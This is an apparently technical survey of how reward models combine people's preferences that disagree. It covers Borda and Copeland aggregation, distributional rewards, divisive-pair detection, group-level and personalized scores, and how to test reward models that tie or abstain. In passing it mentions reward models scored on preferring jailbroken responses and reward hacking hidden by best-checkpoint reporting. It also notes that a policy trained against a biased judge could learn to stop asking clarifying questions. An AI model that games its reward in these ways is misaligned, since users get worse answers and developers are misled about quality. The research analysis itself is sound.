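Suppose people ask a chatbot how to file a late tax return. Response $A$ is short. Response $B$ adds a warning about a penalty that applies only to the self-employed. Of the people who ask, 51% are employees, who each gain 1 from the shorter answer, and 49% are self-employed, who each lose 10 if they miss the warning. The vote is almost tied, but sending everyone $A$ instead of $B$ changes the average outcome by

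$$0.51 \times 1 - 0.49 \times 10 = -4.39$$

A forced choice would favor $A$ by two percentage points. A tie label would record the responses as equally good, although they aren't equally good for anyone. If the employees gained 10 and the self-employed lost 1, the vote would be the same, but the average effect would be +4.61. Asking people twice could show that the two groups' preferences are stable, but not how much each group would gain or lose.

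Using these averages means assuming that one person's gain can be measured against another's loss, which can't be confirmed from votes. But even a developer who rejects such comparisons would still find it useful to know that the pair divides users.

### How a single score combines people

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgment but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the labeler's income. In its example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most users have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training on users' votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and hurts low-income students badly.

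A Bradley–Terry model trained on comparisons from people who disagree ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average win rate against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a reward model that can give each response any score.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Where the loss is lowest, its slope with respect to each score is zero, which requires

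$$\sum_z \sigma(r_y - r_z) = \sum_z P(y \succ z)$$

for every response $y$. (Both sums count $y$ as tying with itself.) The right side is the total of $y$'s actual win rates, and the left side is the total that the scores predict. Since the left side rises with $r_y$, a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher score.

With only two responses, the Borda count agrees with the majority, but adding a third can change the result. Suppose the data also contain a clumsier version of $B$. Everyone prefers $B$ to this copy, but the self-employed still prefer the copy to $A$ because it contains the warning. The table shows the scores with this copy added, and with a clumsier version of $A$ added instead.

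| Responses in the data | Average win rate of $A$ | Average win rate of $B$ | Score of $A$ minus score of $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ and $B$ | 51% | 49% | 0.04 |
| $A$, $B$ and a clumsier $B$ | 51% | 74.5% | −0.71 |
| $A$, $B$ and a clumsier $A$ | 75.5% | 49% | 0.80 |

No one's opinion of $A$ or $B$ changes from row to row. This problem can arise in practice because language models often write near-copies of the same answer. One remedy in the survey by Halpern and colleagues is to give less weight to responses with many close neighbors, but this requires a definition of "close".

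Annotators can also gain by lying. In the second row, the employees could return $A$ to first place by claiming to prefer the clumsy copy to $B$, which would cut $B$'s average win rate to 49%.

Many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair before training. The scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many pairwise majority votes they win. $A$ would come first in every row, but a 51% majority would count as much as a unanimous vote.

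None of these rules accounts for how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The Borda count depends only on where each person ranks a response, so it underweights the loss to a self-employed person who misses the warning, but it also limits the influence of people with extreme preferences.

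The tax example is a hard case because everyone always votes for the response that serves them better. If each person instead followed the Bradley–Terry rule with their own gains and losses, the employees would choose $A$ only 73% of the time and the self-employed would almost never choose it. $A$ would then get 37% of the votes and lose. Mistakes by people with little at stake can make the vote reflect the stakes, but a developer can't count on people's mistakes following this pattern.

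### Learning a distribution of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each response a distribution over possible rewards. The distribution represents aleatoric uncertainty, here the variation due to hidden context. One version outputs a mean and a variance, and the other outputs a probability for each value on a fixed list. The predicted chance that $A$ beats $B$ is the chance that a random draw from $A$'s distribution exceeds one from $B$'s, with equal draws counted as half.

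This model can fit the votes in the second row of the table exactly. Suppose $A$ has a reward of 1 with probability 51% and −1 with probability 49%, while $B$ always has 0.1 and its clumsy copy always has 0. Then $A$ beats each of the others 51% of the time, and $B$ always beats its copy. Single scores can't fit these votes, because if $B$ is far enough ahead of its copy to win every time, $A$ can't be nearly level with both. The width of $A$'s distribution therefore shows that people disagree about $A$.

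It doesn't show how much is at stake, since replacing −1 with −10 would fit the votes equally well. It can also attribute the disagreement to the wrong response. If the data contain the clumsy copy of $A$ instead, the same reasoning gives $B$ the wide distribution, because the method draws the rewards of different responses independently. A developer who avoided responses with wide distributions would then avoid the warning.

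The team tested the method on HH-RLHF, where some annotators judged which response was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. They trained reward models on the combined data without labeling which criterion each judgment used, then measured how often each model preferred a "jailbroken" response (harmful content elicited by a trick prompt) to a safe one. The distributional results are for the version with a fixed list of values.

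| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the jailbroken response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, ranked by the lowest 1% of rewards | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from ranking each response by a reward near the bottom of its range, which penalizes responses that are good by one criterion and bad by the other. The distribution did not help by itself. The team did not train a policy on these rewards.

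The method can also point to problems with the dataset as a whole. The responses explained 63% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness labels and 53% for the harmlessness labels, but only 41% when the two were combined.

Training an ordinary reward model on vote shares is simpler, but Fang and colleagues observed that such a model can represent disagreement only by narrowing the gap between two scores. This makes a pair that divides voters look like a tie.

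### How reward models score divisive pairs

Zhang and colleagues studied the causes of real disagreements in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Formatting contributed to 20% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2, and taste in creative writing contributed to 14% and 22%. Length, ambiguous prompts and errors also contributed. In MultiPref, 20% of the disagreements involved two different ways of refusing a request.

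They trained one Bradley–Terry model on majority verdicts and another on every individual vote. The table shows the average probability each model gave to the response it favored.

| Pairs in the MultiPref test set | Trained on majority verdicts | Trained on all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposes the majority's choice | 78.6% | 66.9% |
| Annotators disagree about the winner | 79.8% | 66.3% |
| Most annotators declare a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% |

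Both models scored divided pairs much like clear wins and quite unlike ties, probably because the responses in a divided pair often differ in some obvious way, such as length. Training on all votes made the model less confident about all pairs, but did not help it distinguish divided pairs from those people agreed on. An LLM judge behaved similarly, naming a winner in 74% of the divided pairs, 73% of the clear wins and 43% of the ties.

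Zhang and colleagues' method also gives each response's reward a mean and a variance, but it learns from all the annotators' judgments, including ties and slight preferences. Unlike Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, it allows the rewards of two responses to be correlated.

To test whether a model can detect division, the team calculated the chance that it rates a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair on which people agree. Guessing would give 50%. On MultiPref, the Bradley–Terry model got 46% when the team treated a small score gap as the sign of division. The new model got 61.5% and predicted preferences just as accurately. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted the full spread of ratings for each response reached 65% but was slightly less accurate on preferences.

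The richer labels seem to matter. A mean-and-variance model trained only on winners and losers, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, got 55% on MultiPref and predicted preferences little better than chance. But even 65% is too low to rely on for individual pairs, so such a detector is better suited to choosing which pairs should get more votes.

The team also used it to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark graded by an LLM judge. Six of these prompts were ambiguous, and one of the models asked for clarification. The judge marked that model down in five of the six. A policy trained against such a judge might learn not to ask, even when asking would be the best response, as in the tax question.

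### What to report instead of one score

A developer who knows that users disagree can have the reward model report this in several ways.

| Output | Data it needs | What it allows the policy to do |
|---|---|---|
| A flag on divisive pairs | Several votes per pair | Ask the user or present both options |
| A distribution over people | Several votes per pair, without identities | Offer several responses or vary them |
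| Separate scores by group | Votes with group labels, and enough from each group | Protect the worst-off group |
| A personalized score | Several votes from each annotator, and a few from each new user | Give each user the response they prefer |

A flag is the easiest option to use, because the developer can keep the ordinary reward model and handle only the flagged pairs differently, but it doesn't show which people prefer which response.

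*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) shows how to learn a distribution over people without knowing who cast which vote. The method trains a small set of reward models so that the total weight of the models favoring $A$ matches the share of annotators who do. For the tax question, two models with weights of 51% and 49% would be enough. The paper also proves that the number of models needed depends on the permitted error, not the number of annotators. But different populations can produce the same vote shares, so the models may not correspond to any real groups.

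The benefit also depends on how the policy uses the distribution. The table gives the average outcome for the tax question relative to sending everyone $B$.

| What the policy does | Average outcome |
|---|---|
| Sends everyone $A$ | −4.39 |
| Sends $A$ to a random 51% of users and $B$ to the rest | −2.24 |
| Sends everyone $B$ | 0 |
| Asks whether the user is self-employed, then answers | +0.51, minus the nuisance of the question |

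Random variation reproduces the vote shares but sends about half the users the wrong answer.

Scoring each group separately would show who needs the warning, but not how badly. Each group in the example is unanimous, so the comparisons give no reason to make one group's score gap larger than the other's. A rule that protects the worst-off group therefore needs ratings or some other evidence of how strong each group's preference is. Halpern and colleagues mention the time people take to answer as one such source in their survey.

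Personalized scores can be cheaper than they sound. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method called low-rank reward modeling, which learns a few basic reward functions that everyone shares. Each person's score is a weighted sum of them:

$$r_{\text{person}} = w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_K v_K$$

Once the basic functions $v_k$ are fixed, we can estimate a new user's weights from a few comparisons. Learning the functions requires a dataset that records which annotator made each comparison, and many public datasets omit this. The record is useful even without personalization because, according to the same survey, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences in the population under mild conditions.

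### Estimating interests before weighing them

Personalization doesn't help when several people must share one response. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies travel plans for groups whose members want different things. An LLM judge that gives a plan one score has to estimate how well the plan serves each traveler and decide how much each traveler counts. The study found that the judge weighs travelers inconsistently.

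Researchers rewrote 60 travel plans, changing the presentation but not the content. In one case, reordering the discussion of three travelers moved a judge's score from 3.5 to 5.5 on a ten-point scale. To isolate the effect of how the judge weighted the travelers, they had it give a weight and a satisfaction score for each one. With eight travelers, changes in these weights typically shifted a plan's score by 14% of the spread among its rewritten versions. Such shifts matter most when some travelers are much happier than others, and the weights make no difference if everyone is equally satisfied.

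Their method, DecompR, fixes the weights before the judge sees any plan and gives more weight to travelers whose needs are harder to meet. It then scores each traveler's satisfaction separately. Here is the paper's illustration:

| Traveler | Satisfaction | Equal weight | DecompR weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many strict requirements | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| No strict requirements | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
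| Some strict requirements | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| **Plan's total score** | | **0.72** | **0.55** |

The team trained a 30-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on these rewards. On a benchmark of 650 planning tasks, training raised the group's average utility from 6.17 to 7.07, compared with 6.50 when the reward was a judge's single score for each plan. The benchmark's fairness score rose from 48.1 to 49.8 with DecompR but fell to 46.4 with the single score.

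These results favor separating the two steps, but they don't show that DecompR's weights are right. The team did not train a policy with separate satisfaction scores and equal weights, so much of the gain might come from judging each traveler separately. A traveler who learned how the weights work could also gain influence by calling every wish a strict requirement.

### Who chooses the rule

Whatever a reward model reports about disagreement, someone must still decide what the policy should do about it. For the tax question, majority rule selects $A$, although $B$ has the highest average benefit. More complex voting rules don't remove this choice. Nash learning from human feedback, for example, trains the policy to do as well as possible in pairwise votes against any other policy. This handles circular majority preferences, but without a KL penalty the policy would give everyone the tax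 answer that omits the warning, because that answer wins every vote.

*Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) distinguishes between applying an aggregation rule, choosing the rule, and having the authority to choose it. An LLM judge can average five people's scores correctly even if nobody authorized it to combine them that way.

Advocates of richer outputs can reply that a single score also requires a choice about how to combine people's preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every preference-learning objective contains a collective decision rule. In an ordinary reward model, that rule is roughly the Borda count, and few of the people it affects know about it. Keeping people's interests separate from the weights given to them makes the rule as easy to inspect and change as a declared tie-breaking rule, but publishing the rule doesn't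 give the developer the authority to impose it.

When a decision must produce one answer for everyone, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank suggest following the example of courts, which issue one binding ruling but also record dissenting opinions.

### Errors, stereotypes and privacy

A reward model should not represent minority votes that are mistakes. If 10% of annotators choose Sydney as the capital of Australia, a model that reproduces the vote shares will include the view that Sydney is correct. Errors contributed to a noticeable share of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

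Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank reply that better instructions and interfaces can reduce errors, but real differences in taste or interest will remain. They also want developers to publish each annotator's votes so that others can investigate the causes of a split. A developer can check answers to factual questions against the facts and keep the distribution of votes for questions where people's needs or tastes differ. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues prove that a developer can remove the reward models that disagree most with the population while keeping the rest fairly well calibrated. But this method measures only how unusual a viewpoint is, so it could remove the views of a small group with a legitimate need along with the errors.

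Group scores carry a different risk. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues point out that demographic traits explain only part of the variation in preferences, and that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. A policy that predicts what a user wants from age or ethnicity will often be wrong, and it needs personal data the user may not want to share. Grouping people by how they vote avoids demographic labels but still requires a record of each person's choices. Personalization can also reinforce a user's existing views.

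These objections are weaker against a distribution learned without identities, but it can represent only the people who voted. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that who the annotators are changes how a model behaves. If few low-income students label the college chatbot's answers, no method of counting the votes will show how many users need to hear about the Pell Grant. Recruiting annotators who resemble the users would address this directly, but Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank report that major developers have disclosed almost nothing about their annotators' backgrounds since 2022.

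When one fact about the user explains the disagreement, the policy can often just ask for it. The tax chatbot needs to ask whether the user is self-employed, but not about their age, ethnicity or voting record.

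## How to test a reward model that may tie or abstain

A reward model that can report ties, probabilities or abstentions needs a test that measures how well it uses them. Most benchmarks can't do this, because they consist of pairs with one declared winner and score the model on how often it picks that winner.

### Why accuracy gives no credit for a tie

On a benchmark that names a winner for every comparison, a tie is never the right answer. Some benchmarks count it as an error, and others give it half credit. Xin and colleagues, for example, give an evaluator of research proposals 1 point for scoring the declared winner higher, 0.5 for scoring the two equally and 0 for scoring the winner lower. When the evaluator has to find the best of four proposals and $k$ of them share the top score, it gets $1/k$ if the best one is among them.

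An evaluator that gives every proposal the same score therefore gets 50% on the pairs and 25% on the groups of four, the same as random guessing. Some reward models do worse. ArmoRM scored 48.4% on pairs of conference submissions and 16% on pairs with one human idea and one from a language model.

When ties get half credit, a model also can't raise its expected score by declaring one. Naming a response that has probability $p$ of being the declared winner scores $p$ on average, and a tie scores 0.5. For the more likely winner, $p$ is at least 0.5, so naming it is at least as good as a tie. Even if two responses are truly equal and a labeler picked one arbitrarily, a correct tie scores no better on average than a coin flip.

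The remedy is to include equal pairs in the test and give full credit for recognizing them as ties. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that, if no tolerance is allowed for small gaps, accuracy on such a test is a weighted average of discriminative ability and specificity. The weights are the shares of unequal and equal pairs, so specificity does not affect accuracy when every pair has a winner.

### The Ties score in RewardBench 2

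Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, included a set of prompts with several right answers. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and in five of them the model must pick the one right response out of four. The sixth, Ties, has 102 prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers and any number of wrong ones. The score combines two checks:

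- Does every right answer score higher than every wrong one?
- Is the gap between right and wrong answers larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring right answers?

The paper calls the result a weighted score but doesn't give the weights. The table applies the checks to four invented reward models. The gap between right and wrong is measured from the lowest-scoring right answer to the highest-scoring wrong one.

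| | Even | Uneven | Wrong order | Always ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Green | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Violet | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Brown (wrong) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Pink (wrong) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Gap between right and wrong | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Spread of right answers | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Right answers all above wrong ones | Yes | Yes | No | No |
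| Gap larger than spread | Yes | No | No | No |

A model that always ties fails both checks, so it gets no credit here. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten doesn't change its test results or its GRPO advantages. If these five answers formed a GRPO group, violet would get an advantage of 0.56 from the even model and −0.35 from the uneven one, even though both models rank it above every wrong answer.

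Passing both checks doesn't guarantee that training treats right answers alike. Suppose a group has six right answers that score 1.2, another right answer that scores 1.0 and a wrong one that scores 0.7. The gap of 0.3 between the wrong answer and the lowest-scoring right answer exceeds the spread of 0.2 among the right answers, but the right answer that scores 1.0 still gets an advantage of −0.67.

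The overall RewardBench 2 score is the plain average of the six domains. Ties therefore makes up a sixth of the total, with only 5% of the prompts. (Viswanathan and colleagues put its share at one sixteenth, which seems to be a slip.) These are some of the published scores, for models from 2024 and 2025:

| Model | Type | Overall | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama, 8B) | Scalar | 84.1 | 81.2 |
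| LMUnit (Llama, 70B) | LLM judge | 80.5 | 90.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 79.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LLM judge | 76.5 | 83.7 |
| Malik and colleagues' own model (Llama, 70B) | Scalar | 76.1 | 88.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen, 4B) | Scalar | 75.5 | 67.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | LLM judge | 75.4 | 67.2 |

Malik and colleagues trained their own model with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on winners and losers, so a reward model can do well on Ties without being trained on tie labels. The training data still matters a great deal. One of their smaller models, based on Qwen 7B, scored 62.4 with one preference dataset, 56.0 with another and 87.6 with both.

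LLM judges have to rate each Ties answer separately because a prompt can have more than 20 of them, according to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms. Malik and colleagues used a ten-point scale, which makes exact ties easy. That helps when the answers are equally good, but judges also give the same rating to answers that aren't. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judges rate responses to 5,000 prompts, ten times each. The ratings bunched near the top of the scale and changed with the random seed, so two equal ratings are weak evidence of equal quality.

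### Choosing the gap that counts as a tie

Anyone testing a scalar reward model on ties must decide how small a difference between two scores counts as a tie. Machine translation researchers faced the same problem with automatic metrics, which score translations much as reward models score responses.

Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, compared translation metrics with expert translators, who marked the errors in each translation. The experts' scores were equal for 53% of the pairs of English–German translations, mostly because neither translation contained an error. The metric COMET-22 gave equal scores to only 1.3% of pairs, while a metric based on GPT-4 did so for 69.6%.

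Deutsch and colleagues count a metric as correct on a pair if it ranks the two outputs as the experts did, including when the experts called a tie. To compare metrics that tie often with metrics that rarely do, they use tie calibration, which tries each gap between two of a metric's scores as the threshold for a tie and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy.

In one of their examples, six translations have human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, and a metric scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Several older measures ignore human ties and would give this metric a perfect score. The table shows the metric's results at different thresholds.

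| Largest gap that counts as a tie | Winners right (of 9) | Ties right (of 6) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 | 60% |
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 67% |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 67% |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 60% |

Thresholds of 1 and 2 are equally accurate but produce different errors, so a developer should also report what share of the metric's ties are correct (precision) and what share of the human ties it identifies (recall).

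This kind of accuracy depends on how common ties are in the test. On the English–German data, a metric that always declared a tie would have scored 53.4%, while the best real metric scored 60.5%. On a test with 10% ties, always declaring a tie would score about 10%.

For a given metric, the best threshold also depends on the share of ties. Suppose that among 100 pairs with a certain small gap, 50 are true ties, the higher-scoring response is better in 35 and the lower-scoring one is better in 15. The best choice is to call all of them ties. If another test has half as many ties but is otherwise the same, the numbers become 25, 35 and 15, and it is better to name the higher-scoring response.

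This may be what happened with the Chinese–English data. Ties rose from 23% of the pairs in 2021 to 41% in 2022, and the best threshold for the metric BLEURT-20 in one year worked poorly in the other. On the English–German data, using the other year's threshold changed accuracy by only about 2%.

Deutsch and colleagues choose each threshold on the test data. This is reasonable for comparing metrics, since all of them have the same advantage, but it overstates how well a threshold chosen in advance would work. A developer using a threshold in training should choose it on separate pairs of the policy's own responses, and recheck it as the policy improves and ties become more common.

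### When several ratings are defensible

Even tests with a tie option usually allow only one correct label per item. But a sarcastic comment may be toxic on one reading and harmless on another, and a careful rater might accept either label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting raters mark every rating that could reasonably apply. The ratings a rater marks for an item are called a response set.

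Suppose 20% of people would accept only "toxic" for a comment, 50% would accept only "not toxic" and 30% would accept both. The table compares these people with two invented judges when each must give a single answer.

| | Only "toxic" | Only "not toxic" | Both | How they choose when both fit | Forced answers of "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 50% | 30% | Flip a coin | 35% |
| Judge 1 | 20% | 50% | 30% | Always say "toxic" | 50% |
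| Judge 2 | 35% | 65% | 0% | Never arises | 35% |

Judge 1 rates the comment exactly as people do, but a test based on forced answers would rank Judge 2 higher. The developer also can't tell from the forced answers that half of the people find "toxic" reasonable. A cautious moderator might want to block the comment for that reason, although 65% of the forced answers are "not toxic".

Guerdan and colleagues prove that no amount of data from forced answers can reveal the response sets unless the task has an option for every combination of ratings. Here, that would mean a "maybe" button with instructions to press it when both labels fit. The framework also covers comparisons with a tie option, where a response set could distinguish a rater who accepts "$A$ is better" or "tie" from one who accepts "$A$ is better" or "$B$ is better", as someone might with the two retirement toasts.

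Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks. They found that forced-choice validation could select a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one selected with response sets. In a toxicity task, forced-choice validation ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh of eight. Measured against response sets, Mistral Small was best, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's.

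But the toxicity dataset contains only forced answers, so the team had to estimate the response sets. In an early version of the study, they assumed that a fraction $\beta$ of the people who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". The table shows how often each judge's decision to allow or block a comment would match people's decisions under this assumption.

| $\beta$ | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
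|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 55% | 84% |
| 0.4 | 42% | 100% |

Which judge is better depends entirely on $\beta$. As the share of comments that count as toxic rises from 6% to 100%, Mistral Small's results are also what one would expect from a judge that blocks nearly everything. The study gives good reason to distrust forced-choice validation, but weaker reason to trust any particular ranking in its place. Collecting real response sets for even a few hundred comments would help settle which judge to use.

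### Matching the measure to the output

For probabilities, the right kind of measure is a proper scoring rule, under which a model gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. If $A$ wins with probability $p$ and the model reports $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

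Lower is better, and the minimum is at $q = p$. The log loss used in training is also proper, but accuracy isn't, because it treats a forecast of 51% the same as one of 99%.

A reward model with a tie option assigns probabilities to three outcomes. Suppose 45% of people prefer $A$, 35% declare a tie and 20% prefer $B$. A model that predicts these percentages has an expected log loss of 1.05. A model that gives $A$ a 90% chance and splits the rest evenly has a loss of 1.70, which is worse than the 1.10 it would get by giving each outcome a third. Both models have 45% accuracy, because both give $A$ the highest probability.

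Proper scores also penalize a reward model whose gaps between rewards are all twice as large as they should be, although this would make no difference to best-of-N or GRPO. A developer who will use the model only for these methods can fit a single scaling factor on separate data before scoring it.

Comparing judges that abstain requires looking at risk and coverage together. Deutsch and colleagues found a case where ignoring coverage reversed the ranking of two translation metrics. An older correlation measure is undefined when a metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score, and evaluators left such sentences out of the average. MaTESe, which ties often, scored 0.281 over 773 sentences, while Metric-X scored 0.270 over 1,133. On MaTESe's 773 sentences, Metric-X scored 0.296.

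A judge that skips hard pairs gains the same unfair advantage. If one judge makes 6 errors on the 60 pairs it decides and another makes 20 errors on all 100, the first looks better, with 90% accuracy against 80%. But if the second makes 4 errors on the 60 pairs where it is most confident, it is the better judge at equal coverage. Plotting each judge's error rate at every level of coverage avoids this problem.

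For error estimates, the basic measure is interval coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true reward. Very wide intervals can achieve this trivially, so the width has to count too. For a 90% interval from $l$ to $u$, the interval score does both:

$$(u - l) + 20 \times \text{distance of the true reward outside the interval}$$

An interval's score is its width plus a penalty if the true reward falls outside it, so lower scores are better. An interval from 0.8 to 1.6 scores 0.8 if the true reward is 1.5 and 2.8 if it is 1.7, while an interval from 0 to 3 scores 3 in both cases. Like conformal calibration, this test requires reference ratings.

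| Output | Suitable measure | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Score for training a policy | Gap between right and wrong answers, relative to the spread of right ones | Large gaps between equally good answers |
| Verdict with a tie option | Accuracy that credits ties, with precision and recall | Always or never tying |
| Probability | Log loss or Brier score | Overconfidence |
| Rating when several are defensible | Agreement with response sets | Rewarding a shared habit of breaking ties |
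| Verdict or abstention | Risk at equal coverage | Skipping hard pairs |
| Score with an error estimate | Interval coverage and width | Intervals that are too narrow or uselessly wide |

### Do these tests predict the trained policy?

Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 scores predict how reward models perform in use. For best-of-N, they had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each prompt from seven other benchmarks. The overall RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. The Ties domain score had a lower correlation, which they attribute to the other benchmarks not testing the same skill.

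The overall score predicted the results of policy training much less well. When 17 of the reward models were used to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO, very bad reward models produced bad policies, but above a score of about 50, a higher score brought almost no further improvement. Comparing these runs with the published Ties scores gives little sign that the Ties score is a better predictor.

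| Reward model's base and training data | Overall | Ties | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, Tulu data, one pass | 55.6 | 40.3 | 60.7 |
| Tulu, Tulu data, three passes | 49.8 | 31.1 | 60.2 |
| Tulu after reinforcement learning, both datasets | 68.7 | 62.8 | 59.8 |
| Tulu, Skywork data, two passes | 66.7 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
| Llama Instruct, both datasets | 72.8 | 76.4 | 54.5 |

The policy started at 54.1, so the reward model with the highest Ties score in this table barely improved on that score. Malik and colleagues attribute the low results in the last two rows to the Llama reward model having a different starting point from the policy, which came from the Tulu family, and to the Skywork data having different prompts from those used in PPO. Other benchmarks also failed to predict these results, including PPE, which Frick, Li and colleagues built from 16,038 human votes and 2,555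 prompts with checkable answers.

This is not a fair test of whether Ties measures something useful. The policy's score is an average over nine standard tasks, which may not show whether the policy has stopped giving some of the right answers to open questions. The reported scores also come from the best checkpoint in each run, which hides any later reward hacking. And PPO doesn't rescale rewards separately for each prompt, as GRPO does, so small gaps between equally good answers should do less harm.

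Viswanathan and colleagues' four reward models provide a little evidence in favor of specificity. With a weak KL penalty, ranking the models by specificity gives the same order as ranking them by their policies' MATH scores. But ranking them by discriminative ability gives nearly the same order, and four models are too few to tell which property mattered. Their merging experiments test specificity more directly, but merging also changed the models' discriminative ability and the size of the training signal, so we can't attribute the better policies that merging sometimes produced to specificity alone.

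No published work seems to have tested whether tie calibration, agreement with response sets, risk at a given coverage or interval coverage predicts the quality of a trained policy. Doing a short training run and having independent judges compare the resulting policies is still a more reliable test than these metrics.
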